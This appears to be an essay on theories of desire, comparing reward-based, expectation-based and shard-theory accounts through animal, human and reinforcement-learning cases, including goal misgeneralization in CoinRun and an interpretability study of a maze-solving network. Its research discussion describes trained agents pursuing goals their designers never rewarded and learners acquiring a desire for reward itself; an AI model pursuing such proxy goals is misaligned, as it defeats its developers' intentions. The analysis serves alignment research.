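| The monkey's situation | Juice counts as a reward | Reward system expects juice to be rewarding | Learned circuits steer it towards juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has never tasted juice | Yes | No | No |
| It has learned what the light means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
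| Juice has just stopped being rewarding | No | Yes, until it learns otherwise | Yes, until experience weakens them |

The first and last rows have human versions in Pober's examples of Marge, who unexpectedly loved frog legs, and Homer, who found his Milky Way far too sweet. On Pober's theory, as on the ordinary view, Marge acquired her desire at the dinner and Homer did want the chocolate. Schultz's description of desire also fits Marge, since he says people may come to desire a reward once they have enjoyed it.

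The examples also involve different kinds of expectation. Marge believed she would hate frog legs, whereas Homer's expectation showed in his watering mouth. Pober counts only expectations that the reward system computes, and treats the watering mouth as a sign of one. So we can't tell from Marge's belief whether she wanted frog legs. If her reward system had associated the smell from the kitchen with chicken, she might have wanted them a little while sincerely denying it.

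On the revised theory, as on Pope and Turner's view, the infant who has never tasted anything sweet doesn't yet desire sweetness. Her sugar circuit is ready to respond, but she hasn't learned any sign of sweetness. This fits the everyday use of "desire" better than the original theory does, but it means that her desire can no longer explain why the first sip was rewarding.

### Why Pober looks to expectation

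Pober's main argument is about timing and doesn't depend on Marge and Homer. A desire most typically makes someone try to get something, and trying comes before getting. When the monkey presses the lever, the juice hasn't arrived, so its reward system hasn't yet registered any received reward. But the monkey's expectation of reward rose as soon as the light blinked. Of the two, only expected reward changes early enough to cause the press.

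Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the press comes from an occurrent desire, while their theory is about standing ones. Pober answers with the light bulb comparison, in which an occurrent desire is a standing desire switched on, just as a lit bulb is the same bulb it was when off. If an expectation switches on before the press, then the standing desire must be the lasting state that produces the expectation.

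The argument is persuasive if occurrent desires are related to standing ones in this way. But a standing state can also explain an action without becoming active just before it. The monkey expects 0.875 from the light after three trials only because juice was rewarding on each of them. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the desire for juice produced the expectation, which then caused the press. They would have more trouble with Homer, whose expectation persisted after the reward that produced it was gone. They would have to say he bought the bar because of a desire he no longer had, or look for some other desire behind the purchase, as Pober does on their behalf.

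Timing might also favour the circuits that steer action, rather than expectation. In some learners, expected reward doesn't select actions and only helps train the part that does. If the monkey's brain works like this, its expectation would rise at the right time without causing the press. Pober therefore needs expected reward to have some motivating force of its own. He notes that Arpaly and Schroeder themselves accept this when they discuss addiction. The dopamine ramps might also be evidence for it, because some researchers think they reflect motivation. However, a modified prediction-error account can explain them too.

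### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea, because an expectation is a prediction that can be false, and a desire isn't false when it goes unsatisfied. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, meaning that a belief should fit the world, while someone with a desire tries to make the world fit the desire. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, the received-reward system avoids the problem because its response determines how large a reward the juice is, so it can't be wrong about how much reward the monkey is receiving.

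Pober replies by borrowing the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state represents and how its owner should use it. Suppose someone believes it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which will turn out true or false. She should give up the belief if she wakes to grey skies, and she should satisfy the desire if she has a machine that controls the weather. Since the difference lies in how she should use each state, Pober concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction.

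This shows that a desire can represent something true or false. It is less clear that expected reward passes Pober's own test. When the juice fails to come on the fourth trial, the error is −0.875 and the monkey's expectation falls. The monkey is revising an estimate to match what happened, which is how people should treat beliefs. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism, which treats reward signals as evidence of value, would class this revision as an ordinary improvement in the monkey's estimates.

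Pober could say that the expectation both changes to match the reward the monkey gets and, in the meantime, moves the monkey to get juice. Tan cites a similar proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that the prediction error both indicates that a reward was larger or smaller than expected and directs the system to adjust its estimate. If one state can do both, the objection doesn't rule out Pober's theory. But it still makes the monkey's desire look partly like a belief about how rewarding juice is, and many philosophers want to keep beliefs and desires separate.

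### Addiction

Pober's disagreement with Arpaly and Schroeder matters in practice for addiction. Addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine, and Pober takes Berridge and Robinson's research to show that this makes an addict's reward system persistently overestimate the reward the drug will bring. He is putting their findings in his own terms, since Berridge and Robinson don't think the brain structures involved compute expected and received reward.

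This could happen if prediction errors never shrink to zero, which Dudhabhate and Costa mention as one proposal in a continuing debate. Suppose a dose brings a reward of 4. With ordinary learning, the reward system's expectation would level off at 4. But suppose the drug also acts directly on the dopamine neurons, so that each dose produces an error of at least 2, whatever the user expected. With a learning rate of 0.5, the expectation rises to 2 after the first dose and by 1 with each dose after that. After nine doses, the expectation is 10, though the drug still brings a reward of 4.

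On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, this user's intrinsic desire has a strength of 4, and the rest of the motivation comes from a faulty prediction. They think people deserve blame for acting on desires that amount to ill will, or from too little good will. They conclude that an addict is less to blame than someone whose equally strong motivation came entirely from desire. On Pober's theory, the expectation is the desire, so the user's desire for the drug has a strength of 10 and this excuse no longer applies. Pober adds that there may well be other reasons to blame addicts less.

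Arpaly and Schroeder's view fits people who say they still take a drug that no longer does anything for them. Tan describes a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues in which people with a history of heroin addiction could earn morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did this for a dose as low as 3.75 milligrams, which gave them no pleasure and which they rated as worthless, but they wouldn't do it for salt water. Tan takes this as evidence that something can be a reward without giving pleasure. Expectation exceeding reward could also explain the result, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

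But their excuse may apply too widely. Homer's reward system also expected more than the chocolate provided, and if he had stolen the bar, hardly anyone would blame him less because it turned out to be too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder could point out that one bite would correct Homer's expectation, while the drug prevents the addict's from ever being corrected. That difference is important and may well be a reason to blame the addict less. But Pober can accept that reason too, since it depends on the damage to the addict's learning and not on whether the craving counts as a desire.

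### An agent in separate parts

A monkey has all the candidates in one brain, but an engineer building an artificial agent can put them in separate files. Tan's example is a program that learns to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart forwards or backwards. The program is an *actor-critic*, in which an actor chooses the push and a critic estimates the reward, V, that each push will bring. After a push, the program subtracts this estimate from the actual reward, r, to get the error, r − V. A positive error makes the program more likely to choose the same push in a similar situation.

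Tan argues that this agent can have desires. The reward theory requires representations, so Tan borrows Shea's account of what makes an internal state represent something. Roughly, the state has to correlate with a feature of the world, and the system has to use this correlation to produce some outcome reliably. A process such as learning must also explain why the system produces that outcome. The trained agent keeps the pole up whichever way the pole tips, and it learned to do so from feedback. Tan concludes that r represents reward in the agent, and that the agent constitutes something as a reward because r helps produce a positive learning signal.

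Tan's argument leaves unclear what the agent desires, though the natural answer is that the pole stays up. Usually, a program outside the agent checks the pole's angle and sends back a reward, r, of 1 while the pole is up. The agent also receives the angle, and its actor and critic use it, but the agent's representation of the angle plays no part in producing r. The agent is like a monkey that sees the juice while a technician tastes it and sends a pulse to the monkey's dopamine neurons.

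Tan's best defence would be that r itself represents that the pole is up, since r is 1 exactly when it is. The agent would then have a crude sense for upright poles, much as the infant's tongue gives her a sense for sugar. However, r correlates just as well with the outside program's reading of the angle, and if the sensor jammed, r would follow the reading and not the pole. On Shea's account, what r represents depends on which correlation directly explains the agent's success. That seems to be the correlation with the pole if success means balancing it, but the correlation with the reading if success means getting reward.

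A reward theorist could deny that the agent has a desire. Nothing in the agent that represents the pole produces the reward it receives, so it does not meet the theory's condition. This is the most straightforward reading of Arpaly and Schroeder, who already accept that behaviour is not essential to desire. But on this reading, whether the agent has a desire depends on where an engineer puts a few lines of code. If she moved the program that checks the angle into the agent and connected it to the agent's own representation of the pole, the agent would gain a desire without any change in how it learned or acted.

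Another possibility is that the desire belongs to a larger system made up of the agent and its reward function. In the monkey's case, that system is the whole animal, and nobody says that its motor cortex alone wants juice. This suggestion works well for a sealed program that computes its own reward, but badly when people provide the reward. If someone rates a language model's answers, the larger system includes the rater, who has other desires too. It would be odd for the model to share in a desire for politeness just because the rater likes polite answers and the ratings train it. The reward theorist would need a reason to include the model and the ratings in the system but leave out the rest of the rater.

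On Pober's theory, the desire could lie in the critic, which is usually part of the agent. The critic has learned to expect more reward when the pole is nearly upright, so the agent could desire an upright pole even though a separate program computes r. In Tan's agent, the critic's estimates also help the actor choose, so the timing argument applies. But in many actor-critic agents, the actor chooses without using the critic's estimates, which only help to train it. Moving the desire to the critic would then put it in a part that doesn't directly affect what the agent does. Some agents have no critic, including the trash robot, whose baseline was a single fixed number.

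For most artificial agents, then, a reward theorist should probably deny that the agent has the desire unless the agent itself detects what earns the reward. The critic is a good alternative only where its estimates influence action. Shard theory makes the question easier because it counts the actor's learned influences on action as desires, wherever the reward came from.

If an engineer removes the reward function, the critic and the update rule after training, the actor will still balance the pole. Shard theory implies that it also keeps whatever values it had, whereas the original reward theory and Pober's revision imply that any desire that depended on the removed parts is gone.

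### Desires in an agent that plans

Agents that plan, by contrast, use their expectations to choose. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that artificial agents that search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of what can reasonably be called acting for reasons. Steve Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes what such an agent would want.

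Byrnes imagines an agent called DEDRA, who makes plans to satisfy her desires, and a simple-minded demon, representing the learning algorithm, who edits those desires. If something has a desirability of 10 for DEDRA but brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers its desirability to reduce the mismatch. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses rough rules, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever DEDRA was thinking about. In the actual algorithm, her desires are the value function together with a learned model of the reward at each step. She can't use the true reward function to evaluate a plan she is only imagining.

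DEDRA's desires are therefore expectations of reward, as Pober's theory says, and they also steer her choices, as shard theory requires. In a planner like this, the two theories largely identify the same part as the desires. A strict follower of Arpaly and Schroeder would instead look for her desires in the reward that the demon uses to correct her. Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to choose one available option over another, so his definition favours the expectations from the start. But DEDRA compares plans and picks the one from which she expects the most reward, and most people would say she has desires without first checking where her rewards came from.

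DEDRA's desires are estimates of reward, but they are not usually desires for reward. Byrnes gives an example similar to blocking. A child learns early that candy predicts certain rewards. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same rewards just as well. Because candy already predicts those rewards, there is no prediction error left, and the demon doesn't make the brain signals desirable. Byrnes still expects many learners to acquire a weak desire for reward, because they will sometimes be thinking about reward when an unexpected one arrives. He thinks a learner that cares only about reward is much less likely.

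The human brain may not separate received and expected reward as neatly as DEDRA does. In textbook algorithms, reward comes from the world and the expectation comes from the learner. Byrnes thinks that when a person who is short of salt considers eating a salty cracker, learned parts of the brain predict that the plan will bring salt. The brainstem, which monitors the body's salt level directly, then rewards the thought itself. This reward depends on both the body's state and what the person expects from the cracker. If Byrnes is right, some of what Arpaly and Schroeder would count as received reward already contains a prediction, and a brain may have no clean boundary between what they call the desire and what Pober calls the desire.

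## A man who turns on radios

Shard theory counts any learned influence on a trained agent's decisions as something like a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn's 1993 example, known as Radioman, suggests that this may be too broad. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The state consists only of this tendency. He doesn't turn radios on to hear music, news or anything else, and he gets no pleasure from it.

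### What the man lacks

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that the man's beliefs and other desires guide his actions, so they are not reflexes. He will enter a room if he believes there is a radio inside, but not if he believes someone has wired it to explode.

These details make the case difficult for theories that define desire by action. Such theories can exclude the stutter by bringing in a person's beliefs, but Radioman does what he believes will turn radios on. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) extends the theory to actions guided by perceptions and memories, and Radioman fits this version too. Pineda-Oliva also considers it typical of desires that they end once people believe they have what they wanted, and Radioman leaves a radio alone once it is on.

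Quinn thought Radioman's state gave him no reason to turn on a radio, even when he had nothing to lose by it, but Quinn wasn't sure whether the state was a desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that it isn't. On their view, a basic desire, which doesn't rest on any other desire or belief, always gives a person some reason to act. If Radioman asked himself what was good about turning on radios, he would find nothing. He could discover his tendency only by watching what he did, and the fact that he keeps doing something doesn't count in favour of doing it. So he has no reason to turn on radios, and therefore no basic desire to.

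The weakest part of this argument is the claim that basic desires always give reasons. Donald Davidson described a man with a yen to drink a can of paint, and many people would say he has a desire but no reason to act on it. Smithies and Weiss reply that he does have a reason, but the prospect of being sick easily outweighs it. Their position is consistent, but an action theorist can just as consistently say that Radioman has a pointless desire. Pineda-Oliva holds that motivation is enough for desire despite the Radioman example.

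Philosophers who think something is missing disagree about what it is. Quinn thought the man would need to believe that turning on radios led to something good. Smithies and Weiss object that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food without any beliefs about value. They think Radioman lacks a feeling, because the prospect of a radio being on doesn't attract him. Michael Smith, a leading defender of the action theory, says the man wouldn't *like* the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. But people can be attracted to something without liking it, as when someone looks forward to a retirement that turns out to bore them.

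Part of the disagreement may arise because "want" has two senses, which Mogensen (2024) distinguishes in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*. A person has a *behavioural desire* for whatever they are motivated to bring about. An *attitudinal desire* also involves a positive emotion towards the thing, or at least a disposition to have one. When President George H. W. Bush agreed to some of the Democrats' demands in 1990, he said he didn't want to but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. He had a behavioural desire to make the deal but not an attitudinal one. Radioman likewise seems to have only a behavioural desire to turn on radios, which explains why Quinn hesitated.

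The distinction matters to philosophers who think that people are better off when they get what they want. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many of them count only "genuine" desires, because otherwise their view would imply that satisfying certain compulsions improves a person's life. The paper finds that several existing accounts of genuine desire are wrong about a range of cases. It proposes two alternatives, and both suggest that an AI system can have genuine desires if it can have desires at all.

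### A reward system that responds to radios

The reward theory seems to handle Radioman easily. Pober says that Arpaly and Schroeder point out that, on their theory, a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Radioman would also need a reward system in which representing a radio as on contributed to a positive learning signal. Quinn says that Radioman has only the disposition, so on this theory he does not desire that radios be on.

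Pober raises a harder case in a footnote but leaves it for other work. Suppose the man's reward system does produce the right kind of signal when he turns on a radio, but nothing else about him changes. He still feels no attraction beforehand and no pleasure afterwards, and he still can't say why he does it. On the reward theory, he now has an intrinsic desire for radios to be on.

If he happened to lean on a shelf and a radio came on, the signal would make him more likely to lean on shelves, perhaps without his noticing. Over the years, his interest in radios would shape many of his other habits. Quinn's original man could use a shelf to turn on a radio if he believed it would work, but a radio coming on would not reinforce anything he did. So the modified man has a lasting organization that the original lacks, and it does some of what people expect a desire to do.

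Even so, most people would probably hesitate to say that he wants radios to be on. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that we shouldn't expect to meet anyone like him, but they can't say that he lacks the desire because he lacks the feelings. He raises the same problem as the motionless creature that learns without feeling anything. The reward theory avoids Quinn's example, but only by tying desire to something that could be present in someone who shows no sign of finding the desired thing appealing.

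### Is the juice reflex a desire?

Suppose that when Radioman was small, his grandmother gave him a biscuit whenever he turned on her radio, and the rewards strengthened whatever led him to do it. The biscuits stopped long ago, but the tendency remains. He now has a radio shard. Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions, so by their definition he values turning on radios.

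The infant's early reflex of reaching for a pouch, which is part of her juice shard, looks even less like a desire. Radioman will look for a radio in the next room, but the baby doesn't respond to a pouch behind her. Her reflex is more like the stutter than like Radioman's search.

Pope and Turner could fairly reply that they set out to explain values and never claimed to define desire. But their claim that the baby comes to value juice, and not the activity of her sugar circuit, is interesting mainly because it seems to be about what she is after. If it meant only that the sight of a pouch moves her arm, we couldn't tell from it whether she was after juice, sweetness or something else.

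A defender of shard theory could instead count a shard as a desire only if it works through a model of the world and a planner. The toddler who crawls round the sofa to fetch her juice would then have a desire, but the baby with only the reflex would not. The drawback is that relatively few shards would qualify, since Pope and Turner think most are no more goal-directed than a thermostat.

Radioman still meets this stricter rule, because he has a good model of where the radios are. Planning may explain why he opens a particular door without giving him any reason to care about the radio behind it. The same limit applies to Butlin's suggestion that artificial agents can act for reasons if they search ahead, since such an agent can choose a step because of where it leads without having any reason to want to get there.

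Alternatively, desire might come in degrees. This suits the juice story, in which the baby progresses from reaching to turning round to planning, with no obvious day on which she starts to want juice. But the features of desire don't increase together. Radioman is highly flexible and feels nothing, while a baby who is delighted at the sight of a pouch but can't yet crawl has feeling but little flexibility. Ranking their desires would require deciding how to weigh flexibility against feeling.

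It seems best to call a shard a behavioural desire once it works through predictions of an action's outcome, and to leave open whether it is also an attitudinal desire. This definition excludes the reflex and allows the toddler's search for juice. It also makes part of the dispute testable, because an influence that works through predictions should change when the predicted outcome loses its appeal.

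### The bird and the red pellets

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) anticipated the idea that reward shapes circuits and that this explains what those circuits do. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before the bird learns this, some state of its visual system already tends to occur when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet and finds it good to eat. After some repetition, the visual state starts to cause pecking.

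For Dretske, behaviour of this kind is an action if it meets three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, here the red pellets. The system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would rarely have led to food, and the connection would not have formed. The state therefore causes pecking because of what it indicates. Dretske concludes that it represents red pellets, and is even a simple kind of belief that they are there.

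This closely resembles Pope and Turner's account of the juice reflex, and it also explains why the content of an internal state matters to what the state does. The trash robot is another example. Its trash input ended up with far more weight than its blue-wall input because only the trash reliably went with reward.

But on Dretske's account, the bird that learns to peck acquires something closer to a belief than to a desire. Its desire is whatever makes palatable food reinforce its behaviour, the idea that Schroeder developed into the reward theory. Dretske is therefore a precedent for both accounts.

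Daniel Dennett asked why the connection between state and behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could also set it up. Without this requirement, a thermostat would count as performing actions, since it has a state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating. So would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to defend the requirement only by pointing out that it excludes these cases. He suggests the requirement might also rest on the idea that agents need some independence from the information that went into making them, but he accepts it without fully defending it.

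### A classifier with no goals

Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigns a probability to each category for a given image. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the network's weights to make that label more likely next time. Eventually, images of pandas produce a pattern of activity that causes the output "panda" because training preserved the weights linking the two. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but like a heart, it has a function without being an agent or trying to achieve anything.

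This is a problem for shard theory too. An engineer could train a similar classifier by giving it a reward of 1 for each correct label. Similar rewards would have produced its panda-detecting computations, and those computations would affect its output in a particular context. They look like a shard, but this network would be no more interested in pandas than the original classifier.

Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks a goal because its answers don't affect which image comes next, and its learning rule would ignore such an effect if there were one. Reinforcement learning usually takes account of what an action leads to. Suppose that in a game, going left scores 1 point and ends the game, while going right scores nothing but leads to a ledge, where jumping scores 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 9, so a learner that has discovered the jump will prefer to go right. It does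 so because going right makes the jump possible, and Butlin calls this *instrumental behaviour*.

Butlin therefore adds a condition to Dretske's. An agent must learn to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must have the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction. Butlin argues that all and only the systems that meet this condition have goals. A learner acquires goals gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and keeps them even if an engineer stops all further learning.

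The condition concerns a system's history, so two networks that behave the same way can differ in whether they have goals. Suppose an engineer records everything the game-player does and trains a second network to copy it, using the recorded moves as labels. The copy will go right just as reliably, but Butlin says it has no goals, because its own learning never responded to where the moves led. He compares this to biology, where many philosophers think that a trait's function depends on what past selection favoured it for. The comparison helps explain why the original network can fail at a goal while the copy merely produces the wrong output. It is less useful for predicting what the networks will do, since both will do the same thing.

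By this standard, the trash robot in the worked example has no goal of tidying. Each update depended only on the reward for that grab, and nothing in the calculation let one grab affect what the robot saw next. The infant meets the standard, because turning round brought her no sugar and she learned to do it because it brought the pouch into view. But her early reflex also meets it, since reaching for the pouch gave her no sugar until she drank. So would Radioman's habit, if he learned it by turning on a radio and then taking the biscuit his grandmother held out. Butlin accepts results like these, and says he isn't trying to capture what it is to have a goal in mind or to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit.

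### Spoiling the sugar

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. They make the result of an action less attractive and see whether the animal still performs it. In an experiment published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. Adams then gave the rats pellets without the lever. He made half of each group ill with lithium chloride after they ate, so they developed an aversion to the pellets. The other rats also received the drug, but at a different time from the pellets.

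When the lever came back, pressing it no longer produced anything, so no rat could learn to stop by pressing and getting a disgusting pellet. Among the rats with 100 rewarded presses, those with the aversion pressed less than those without it. Among the rats with 500, the aversion made no detectable difference. The natural interpretation is that the less experienced rats pressed because they expected sugar and wanted it, whereas after long practice the lever itself triggered the press.

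The test shows what controls a particular action, not everything the animal wants. A rat that has made 500 presses may have wanted sugar very much before it was ill and still pressed out of habit. Similarly, if the infant had both a reflex and a real desire for juice, a bad batch might end the desire but leave the reflex.

Radioman would be an awkward experimental subject because he does not like anything about a radio being on, so an experimenter would have nothing to spoil. The experimenter could attach bad consequences to turning on radios, and Radioman would then avoid radios as he avoids explosives, but that would only show that he has other desires.

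### A matching test for a network

Researchers could run a similar test on a trained network. Suppose an engineer rewards a network for fetching juice from the kitchen of a simulated house. She then puts it in an empty room, hands it juice, and penalizes it for drinking until it refuses. She returns it to the house without rewarding it or changing its weights further. She should measure which way it turns first, before any juice is in view, because a network that walked to the kitchen and then refused to drink would have changed only its response to the juice itself.

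She would also need to train a second network the same way in the house, then penalize it for drinking milk in the empty room. This network would serve as a control, like Adams's control rats. If both networks stopped going to the kitchen, the penalties had probably just disrupted their behaviour in general.

If only the network with the aversion to juice stayed away, its route must have depended on what it predicted was in the kitchen and how attractive that now was. This would be good evidence of a behavioural desire for juice. If it went to the kitchen as readily as the control network, its route was a habit. The trash robot would fail a test like this. If its trainer punished it for some other action with trash, using separate weights, it would still grab trash as often as before. A robot that planned by predicting how much trash each action would put in the can, and evaluating that result,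 would change its behaviour at once.

According to shard theory, a single shard could produce both results. The penalties might weaken the juice shard's bids for every plan that leads to juice, without affecting an old tendency to turn left at the front door. The engineer could test for this by moving the juice to the bedroom and letting the network see it there before she made it unpleasant. If the network then avoided the bedroom but still turned towards the kitchen, it would have both an aversion that guided its plans and a habit that no longer led it to juice.

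Passing the test would satisfy an action theorist, but not Smithies and Weiss, who would ask whether the prospect of juice had ever attracted the network. Arpaly and Schroeder would not be satisfied either, because the penalties came from the engineer's program and the network produced no learning signal during the final test. They would take the test to show how the network used what it had learned about juice, and would still need to know whether its own representation of juice had ever helped produce the signal that trained it.

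## A maze-solving network

The juice-fetching network in that test is imaginary, but researchers have trained real networks to fetch objects in simulated worlds and then moved the objects. Where a network goes afterwards is evidence of what training taught it to pursue. Researchers also looked inside one maze-solving network for the parts that control where it goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

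In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

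They call this *goal misgeneralization*. In a new setting, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't reward. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But getting the coin and running to the right required the same actions in training, so the updates could strengthen either tendency, just as the robot's updates strengthened its responses to both the trash and the blue wall.

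More varied training largely fixed the problem. Far fewer agents missed the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The keys may have become an end in themselves, like the mother's presence in Schroeder's example, or the agent may have kept a habit from levels where every key was useful.

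The CoinRun agent's actor and critic also learned different things. The critic's estimate of future reward was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The agent would want to be at the wall if its desires lay in its critic, but to keep going right if they lay in its actor.

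### Cheese near the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which brought a reward of 10 and ended the run. A network trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Other networks were trained with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around that corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, trained with a region five squares by five. Turner supervised the project.

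This network has 3.5 million weights and was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. In training, going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. Yet when the cheese was elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the corner, and in a few mazes did neither.

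Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go to the cheese.

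The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. But an agent whose goals never change could also choose according to distance. Suppose it always values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. If the corner is 4 steps away, it is worth 6 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.9. Cheese 10 steps away is worth about 3.5, so the agent goes to the corner. Cheese 5 steps away is worth about 5.9, so it goes to the cheese.

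Two findings count against this simpler explanation. An agent with fixed values should also consider the distance from the fork to the corner, but that distance alone predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". Such an agent should care only about the number of steps, but the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to have a separate effect, as if seeing cheese nearby attracted the mouse.

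The second finding is fragile. Removing the straight-line distance from the fork lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also checked 13 networks, including this one, with different training regions. The effect was in the expected direction in nine, absent in three and reversed in one.

The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%. The mouse was most attracted to cheese that was close to where cheese had been in training. Shard theory predicts this, but so does almost any account of learning, since trained networks generally do best on inputs like those they were trained on.

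### Eleven channels

By about its halfway point, the network has turned the picture of the maze into 128 *channels*. Each is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the high activations in eleven of the channels moved with it.

The researchers tested whether these channels affect the mouse's choices by replacing the channels' activations with ones copied from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, copying activations from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

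A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the probabilities of the mouse's moves changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same location and by 1.26% when its location was random. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The eleven cheese channels therefore seem to carry both the location of the cheese and other information that affects behaviour. Mini and colleagues expected a stronger result. They suggest that they may have picked channels with large effects of every kind, and that an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

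The researchers could also redirect the mouse. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored these edits by the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that the mouse would take each step of the shortest path to the target:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all possible targets, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. The score is an average probability per step, so on a ten-step path with a score of 0.695, the mouse has a probability of 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6%, of going straight to the target. With a score of 0.647, the probability is about 1.3%. The mouse may still arrive after a detour, so these percentages understate how often it reaches the target. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so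 other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the concern that edits like these often push activations outside the range a network normally produces. This matters most for the value of 5.5, which Mini and colleagues chose because it worked well, and less for the copied activations, which came from real mazes. Even so, eleven channels from one maze and 117 from another may form a combination the network would never normally produce.

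### A location or a motive

The edits worked least well for targets far from the route to the corner, and the mouse also tended to ignore real cheese far from the corner. So the edits seem to change where the network registers cheese, but not what determines whether the mouse goes there.

Another experiment supports this interpretation. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations at every step. This made the mouse much less likely to take the path to the cheese, and it often moved as if the maze contained no cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, perhaps because the network had already detected the cheese.

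The channels therefore resemble a belief about where the cheese is more than a desire for it. If a woman who wants coffee hears from a friend that the nearest café is on the next street, she will walk there, but the friend has changed only her belief, not how much she wants coffee. A defender of the shard reading could reply that any motive must consist of simpler parts, and that a signal the mouse tends to follow is one of them. That is reasonable, but the motive would also have to include whatever draws the mouse to the location. The experiments show that later parts of the network do this, but not how they do it.

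The pull towards the corner seems to be partly separate from the pull towards the cheese. The researchers made a similar adjustment from two versions of a maze, one of which had an open path further into the corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. When they added this adjustment and removed the cheese signal at the same time, each change still had its usual effect.

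### Two goals or one goal with errors

A competing interpretation is that the network has only one goal, the cheese, and makes mistakes in mazes unlike those it trained on. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes how such mistakes could arise in the same network. Some channels in a later layer signal directions. When the cheese is in its usual region, a high total in channel 121 almost always means that the path to the cheese leads up, and the mouse goes up. When the cheese is elsewhere and the total is high, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time, but the cheese usually isn't in that direction. In similar tests of channel 73, which signals "right", the mouse went right 98% of the time, although the cheese was in that direction only 33% of the time.

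The post also reports a test in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up seldom helps. Removing one of these signs, by setting channel 121 to zero, raised the share of runs in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. So the mouse may want the cheese but follow signs that are reliable only in familiar settings.

Two facts make this reading less convincing. Channel 55 marks the cheese correctly even when it is far from the corner, so the network still represents the cheese's location at that stage. The mouse also tends to head for the top right even when there is no cheese in the maze. A person might check the hook by the door for lost keys out of a general wish to find them, but the network receives the whole maze as input and has nothing to search for.

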